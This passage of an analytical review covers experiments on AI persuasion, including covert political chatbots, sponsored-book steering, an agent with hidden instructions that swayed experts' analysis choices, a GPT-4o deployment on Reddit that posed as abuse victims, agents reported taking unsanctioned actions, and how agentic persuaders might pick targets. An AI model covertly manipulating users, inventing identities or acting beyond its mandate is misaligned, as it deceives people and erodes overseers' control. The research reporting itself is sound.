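- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

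The eight covert weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

With a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations is about 11 points on a 0 to 100 scale, close to what AI achieved in the British experiments. The participants were therefore about as easy to persuade as other people, and the covert chatbot's failure needs another explanation. Chance is an unlikely one. If the three groups were about the same size and the analysis adjusted for starting opinions, the margin of error would be around 0.05 standard deviations. The covert effect could then be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate, but it would still be less than a quarter of the effect of one open conversation.

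Small pushes can add up only if they arrive faster than they fade. Suppose each week's push moves opinion by *a* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. Then:

total after n weeks = a × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If 40 per cent of each push survives a month, about 81 per cent survives a week. Weekly pushes of 1 point would then add up to 4.3 points after eight weeks and could never exceed about 5.3. The measured total of about 1 point implies weekly pushes of only a quarter of a point. This is a rough model, and if a small part of each push lasts for many months, the total could keep rising slowly for several years.

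The experiment measured persuasion as people would encounter it in ordinary use, so their exposure depended on how often they talked to a chatbot about economic policy. Someone who mostly asked for recipes and help with emails would have encountered very little. The result therefore suggests that a general-purpose assistant would do little to shift public opinion, but it is weaker evidence about people who discuss politics with a chatbot every evening or are emotionally attached to it.

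Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Earlier results in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) support this conclusion. Models instructed to argue for a side were clearly persuasive, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said would matter. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies in which models shifted people's political views without instructions to persuade.

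### Getting people to act

Researchers usually study opinions because they are easy to measure, and assume that whatever changes opinions more will also change behaviour more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro spent about seven minutes asking people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

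In the first experiment, people who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who chatted about something neutral. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely. They also gave slightly more money to the organisation, about 8 pence more in the first experiment. Some of the increase in signatures may have come simply from spending seven minutes on the subject, because the control group had discussed something else.

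The AI's effect on support for a petition did not predict its effect on signing. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points, these figures alone cannot rule out a moderate correlation. The 95% confidence intervals are about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second.

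The comparison between prompts is more convincing, because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first experiment, the fact-heavy information prompt from 2025 increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it did no better at getting signatures (12 points, compared with 13 for the others). In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act produced 21.2 points, and a prompt that combined all the strategies produced 23.7.

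This limits what we can learn from the contests with experts. The facts AI presents seem to explain its lead over debaters, but they do not appear to be what makes people sign a petition. AI raised more money than professional canvassers, so it can also outdo people at prompting action, but probably for a different reason.

The limits on changing opinions and on prompting action also differ. AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but gained signatures mostly among those who did. Firm supporters have little room to move further on the opinion scale, but may never have done anything for the cause. Experiments that measure only opinion would miss the effect on this group, and a model could reach its limit in changing opinions and still have many supporters left to mobilise.

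But better technique may not help much with mobilisation. All eight strategies worked, and the signing rate was only 7.5 points higher with the best than with the worst. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to start a conversation at all. The actions were also easy, since signing a petition takes a minute, while changing one's diet or getting vaccinated takes far more effort.

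### Choosing a book

Shopping is a promising setting for covert persuasion because shoppers come asking for advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

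| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

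The accuracy scores are low mainly because most people noticed no promotion, and the researchers scored them as zero. Labels and a warning reduced the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a short warning cut political persuasion by about half. Shoppers may not mind that a book is sponsored if the chatbot has made it sound enjoyable.

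The chatbot that hid its persuasion had half the effect of the unrestricted one, measured as the increase over the 20 per cent expected by chance. Concealment alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the political chatbot had only a tenth of the effect of an open conversation. Every shopper in the book experiment had to discuss the subject and choose at once, whereas users of the political chatbot may rarely have raised the policy and may already have had a view on it.

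Afterwards, participants could exchange their book for one dollar, and roughly two-thirds did. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep their book as the others, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. But people who would rather have a dollar than the book they just picked cannot have cared much which one they picked, and people are easy to steer between options they value almost equally. The same chatbot might have far less influence over the choice of a car.

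The five models in the experiment, from GPT-5.2 to the open model Qwen3 235b, did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence that persuasiveness has levelled off, because with about 80 people per model in each condition, a comparison between two models has a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

### Influence on experts' decisions

Experts might resist persuasion better than other people, at least on questions in their own field. In the Anthropic study *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference about an hour to analyse data with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For a fictional farming cooperative, the specialists had to estimate the benefit of an advisory programme and recommend whether to expand or end it.

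They faced four choices of method, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to weight all farms equally or give larger farms more weight. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that answer and to concede if the data clearly went against it.

The specialists chose a given option about 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent of the time when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that specialists who had already taken the opposite side switched in 60 per cent of cases. Asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

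A separate coin flip set the agent's preference on the final recommendation, where the agent's effect was only 17 points and not significant (p = 0.069). The agent may have influenced the recommendation more through the earlier choices of method. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The exact figure is unreliable because fifty people is a small sample for such a model.

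An effect of 72 points is far larger than any in the political experiments, but it comes from decisions where the evidence favoured neither answer and the specialists had no stake in the result. Herdağdelen and colleagues cannot say whether the specialists were persuaded or just went along, which would have been a sensible way to save time when both options were defensible. The specialists knew statistics, not farming, and Wright suggests that experienced farmers might have been harder to influence. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so a well-informed colleague might have had just as much influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

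Despite these reservations, the study shows that a small effect on voters does not imply a small effect everywhere. The specialists relied on the agent to do their work, and it could try to persuade them as they made each decision.

### Persuaders that choose their own targets

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the audience and brought it to the AI. An agentic persuader would pick its own targets, find out about them, try different approaches and follow up over days or weeks. This could raise AI's total influence even if its arguments stopped improving.

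The largest gain would probably come from reaching people, a step that paid experiments largely skip. If 2 per cent of the people an agent writes to agree to a conversation, and each conversation moves opinion by 13 percentage points, the average effect on everyone it wrote to is 0.26 percentage points. Doubling the response rate would raise this average as much as doubling the persuasive effect, and may be much easier.

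An agent can also learn faster by trial and error when it measures responses rather than persuasive effect. It would need about 3,800 messages per version to detect a rise in the response rate from 2 to 3 per cent, compared with some 14,000 conversations per tactic to detect a 1-point difference in persuasive effect. Measuring responses also would not require asking people for their opinions afterwards.

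Repeated conversations could partly make up for forgetting. If a monthly conversation always added 13 pp, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survived each month, the total would level off at about 22 pp. That is probably too high, because the second conversation would contain fewer new arguments than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the open questions.

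Researching each target may improve persuasion less than people expect, since giving a model personal data made little difference in 2025. The research would be more useful for deciding whom to contact and what to ask them to do. An agent collecting signatures, for example, would do best to look for people who already agree.

Agents would still face limits. People have only so much attention, rival agents could argue the other side, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms may tighten the checks that decide who can contact whom. People may also resent being contacted by an agent, and one that follows up five times could annoy more people than it persuades. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most experiments force participants to encounter the AI's arguments and don't measure whether they consider such contact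 legitimate.

There is very little direct evidence on any of this. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists cases of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and of extremists using it to expand recruitment, but adds that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is. In August 2026, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that some agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

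Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which AI agents bought and sold on people's behalf, comes closest to comparing stronger and weaker agents. Agents running Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than agents running Haiku, yet their users rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. This suggests that a more capable model can still negotiate better prices without the losing side noticing. But the agents were dealing with each other, and a model's concessions to another model are weak evidence of how people would respond.

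A direct test would compare an agent with the same model confined to a single conversation. It would have to count everyone the agent tried to reach, including those who never replied, and measure their opinions again several months later.

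## 2024 to 2026: does the laboratory lead appear in real campaigns?

Outside experiments, persuaders have to find people who will listen without being paid to. By the end of 2026, campaigns, governments and one group of academics had all tried using AI to persuade such people, mostly with much weaker results than the experiments would suggest.

### Real voters in paid conversations

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on voters around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual, and to tailor its case to each person's political preferences.

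Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a conversation with a model raised support for the candidate it argued for by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the gain remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than existing supporters, and talking about policies worked better than talking about personality.

In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by up to 10 points. The Star's *Studies* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author, as saying that roughly one in ten respondents there switched when asked how they would vote that day. That figure measures stated intentions straight after a chat, when effects are largest.

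Americans probably moved less because they already knew so much about Harris and Trump. The Massachusetts results fit this explanation, since chatbots there shifted opinion on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by at least 10 points.

These were voters in real elections, but Nature Asia (2025) notes that they had agreed to take part and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign has to get voters' attention before it can try to persuade them.

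### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI mainly to make advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made ads by May 2026. By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Spending reached $137 million in October, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

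Political campaigns spent a final total of $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle, and 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). This was less than 3 per cent of all ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*, 2026).

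The true amount is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own monitoring, and Rogelberg reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the lack of disclosure.

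Spending on these ads is weak evidence of the ability the experiments measured, because an AI-made ad is still a short video that cannot answer a viewer's objections.

Text-message chatbots are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns give a language model approved material and have it text thousands of voters a day to record their concerns and sometimes to try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia.

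Few voters answered. Tadepalli cites CBS News for one campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters responded. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gave higher figures in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). He said 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts.

He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both sets of figures can be right if each voter got several texts or if many replies did not become conversations. Some responses may have been only requests to stop.

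Voters already receive so many campaign texts that many ignore them, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Better arguments will not sway people who never open the message.

### Reach and effect per conversation

A campaign's average effect on the people it contacts depends on two separate quantities:

average effect = share who have a conversation × persuasive effect per conversation

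Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to text 100,000 voters, 1.7 per cent reply, everyone who replies has a proper conversation, and each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points on how people vote. The average effect across everyone texted is 0.017 × 5, or 0.085 points, which is a gain of about 85 votes. In a paid experiment, where everyone takes part, the same chatbot would have an average effect of 5 points.

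An AI's influence on an election therefore depends partly on how many people are willing to talk to it. That influence could stay close to zero even as the AI becomes steadily more persuasive, and could grow after the AI stops improving if more people become willing to talk to it.

In one experiment from Chen and colleagues' 2025 cost comparison, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. To estimate the cost per vote, they treated those 5 points as votes and divided the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person.

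For the video, they assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views on YouTube. They also assumed that an ad interrupting someone's viewing has 1 per cent of the effect it has in a survey, where people must pay attention. For the chatbot, they recruited people through ads on Meta's platforms, with and without an offer of $1, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific. They made no such reduction to the chatbot's effect.

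The second row of the table, which is not in the paper, uses an estimate that an ad would keep about 14 per cent of its survey effect. This was the median estimate among the 12 academics and campaign practitioners whom Chen and colleagues surveyed.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Video, keeping 1% of its survey effect | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
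| Video, keeping 14% | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Simon quotes the journal version's figures of $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. But the chatbot's advantage depends almost entirely on the assumption that the video keeps 1 per cent of its survey effect, the lowest estimate any of the 12 experts gave. At just over 2 per cent, the video is cheaper than all three ways of using the chatbot.

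The estimate of the chatbot's full effect is also optimistic. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

Getting enough people to talk to the chatbot was a bigger problem than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. An effect of 5 points on those people averages out to about 0.04 points across everyone who saw the ad, almost the same as the 0.05 points assumed for the video.

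Almost all of the $3.68 went on advertising. Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation, so cheaper models would save a campaign very little. A chatbot that was twice as persuasive would halve the cost per vote but wouldn't reach more people.

### Covert persuasion online

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Such operations can ignore disclosure rules and the truth, so they could show what AI can do without those limits. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many of the operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

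The reports show that producing fluent text does not create an audience. They are weaker evidence about how persuasive the text was, because hardly anyone read it. OpenAI can report only the operations it caught using its products, so the record may leave out the most skilful ones.

AI did far better in the one well-known covert test on people who were already paying attention. Linch reports that when University of Zurich researchers secretly had GPT-4o post on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, it reached the 98th percentile of real users for persuasiveness.

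The researchers had not asked the forum's users for consent, and the model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People may have shared painful experiences or taken advice because they believed these identities were real. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash.

The deception also makes the result hard to interpret. A false personal history can make an argument more convincing, and most of the human users presumably did not invent one, so the ranking reflects more than the quality of GPT-4o's arguments. Linch thinks the lies make the test more realistic in one respect, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. The audience was also unusual, because people on that forum had asked strangers to change their minds.

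### What the election results can reveal

Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli argued that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, it should have left visible traces by now. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, so if the ads changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He added that campaigns acknowledged the ads were not very effective.

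The election results count against very large effects but can't rule out small ones. If AI ads could move voters by ten points, the party that used them most would probably not have fallen so far short of its polls. But if the ads had gained Republicans half a point, the polls would have missed by 4.5 points without them instead of 4, and nobody could tell the difference. Polls would also have picked up any change of mind before the interviews, so only a late effect would appear as a polling error.

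Pro-Democratic ad spending also makes it harder to isolate any effect of Republican AI ads in Georgia and North Carolina. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, it made up 93 per cent of ad spending in Georgia's Senate race and 84 per cent in North Carolina's in the second half of October.

The inference is weakest for chatbots, because the spending was on ads. An average effect of 0.085 percentage points on votes would be hard to detect even in a randomised trial. The trial would need more than 5 million voters in each group by the usual sample-size formula, assuming a standard deviation of 50 points for a yes-or-no choice.

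Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people only after they reply, half to a persuasive chatbot and half to one that discusses something neutral. Comparing the groups would measure persuasion separately from reach, which the response rate would show. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,600 people per group, or some 92,000 texts per group at a response rate of 1.7 per cent.

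### Easy experiments or slow adoption?

Tadepalli's explanation for the missing effects is more convincing than his inference from the polls. Participants in experiments volunteer their attention for long conversations full of information, whereas a canvasser has to start talking before the voter shuts the door. Participants also treat the AI as a trusted source by default, and Tadepalli suspects that people who sign up don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

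The comparison of transcripts by Chen and colleagues supports part of this, because even people who chose to talk through Meta seem to have been less receptive than paid participants. The point about weak beliefs is less certain, because in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the people whose views shifted most had started out opposed to the candidate.

Simon also sees a gap between experiments and the world, but mainly emphasizes attention. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to persuade people even to engage with chatbots outside experiments. The contrast between the ignored propaganda accounts and the successful ones on ChangeMyView fits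 this view well, although lying gave the ChangeMyView accounts an extra advantage.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. This is consistent with AI's victory over elite debaters because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, mass persuasion and deception. An AI could be the best in the world at typed policy arguments and still be worse than professionals overall.

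Linch is moderately uncertain about the estimate and bases it more on an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than on the experiments. But low ability, low reach and low use would all produce the same impression.

The experiments could also understate what the models can do. Linch notes that published tests lag behind the newest models, and that practical and ethical constraints prevent researchers from drawing out their full abilities. One of Linch's examples is that GPT-4o ranked 20 percentile points higher on Reddit than in OpenAI's own test. But raters in OpenAI's test judged arguments, while the Reddit test involved people whose own views were being challenged, so the difference has several possible causes.

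This argument is mainly about the effect per conversation. If 1.7 per cent of contacted voters respond, doubling a 5-point effect would raise the average effect on all contacted voters only from 0.085 to 0.17 points. More capable AI would help more if it also got more people to reply.

Slow adoption is another possible reason for the lack of visible effects, because a technology that few campaigns have tried cannot have changed many votes, however well it works. Convos, a company that builds campaign chatbots, worked with ten campaigns in its first year and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, but had reached only about half that number by July, according to OPB. Political consultants surveyed by their trade association still valued AI mostly for internal work such as drafting proposals and summarising research (AAPC, 2026).

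However, spending on AI-made ads rose from almost nothing to $187 million within one election cycle, so campaigns can adopt AI quickly when they see a benefit. AI saves money on ad production from the first day, while campaigns still need evidence that a chatbot wins votes. Slow adoption therefore explains part of the missing effect, but the low response rates suggest that chatbots would have had limited influence even if every campaign had used them.

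Chatbots' political reach could grow quickly if voters start the conversations themselves. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). That is about one adult in five, though many will never ask about politics. McQue reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

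These assistants have the audience that campaign chatbots lack, but AI companies control the assistants, and campaigns cannot simply tell them whom to support. A company that wanted to influence an election could do so without texting voters. Its influence would still depend on how often people brought up politics, which may be why eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion so little in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.
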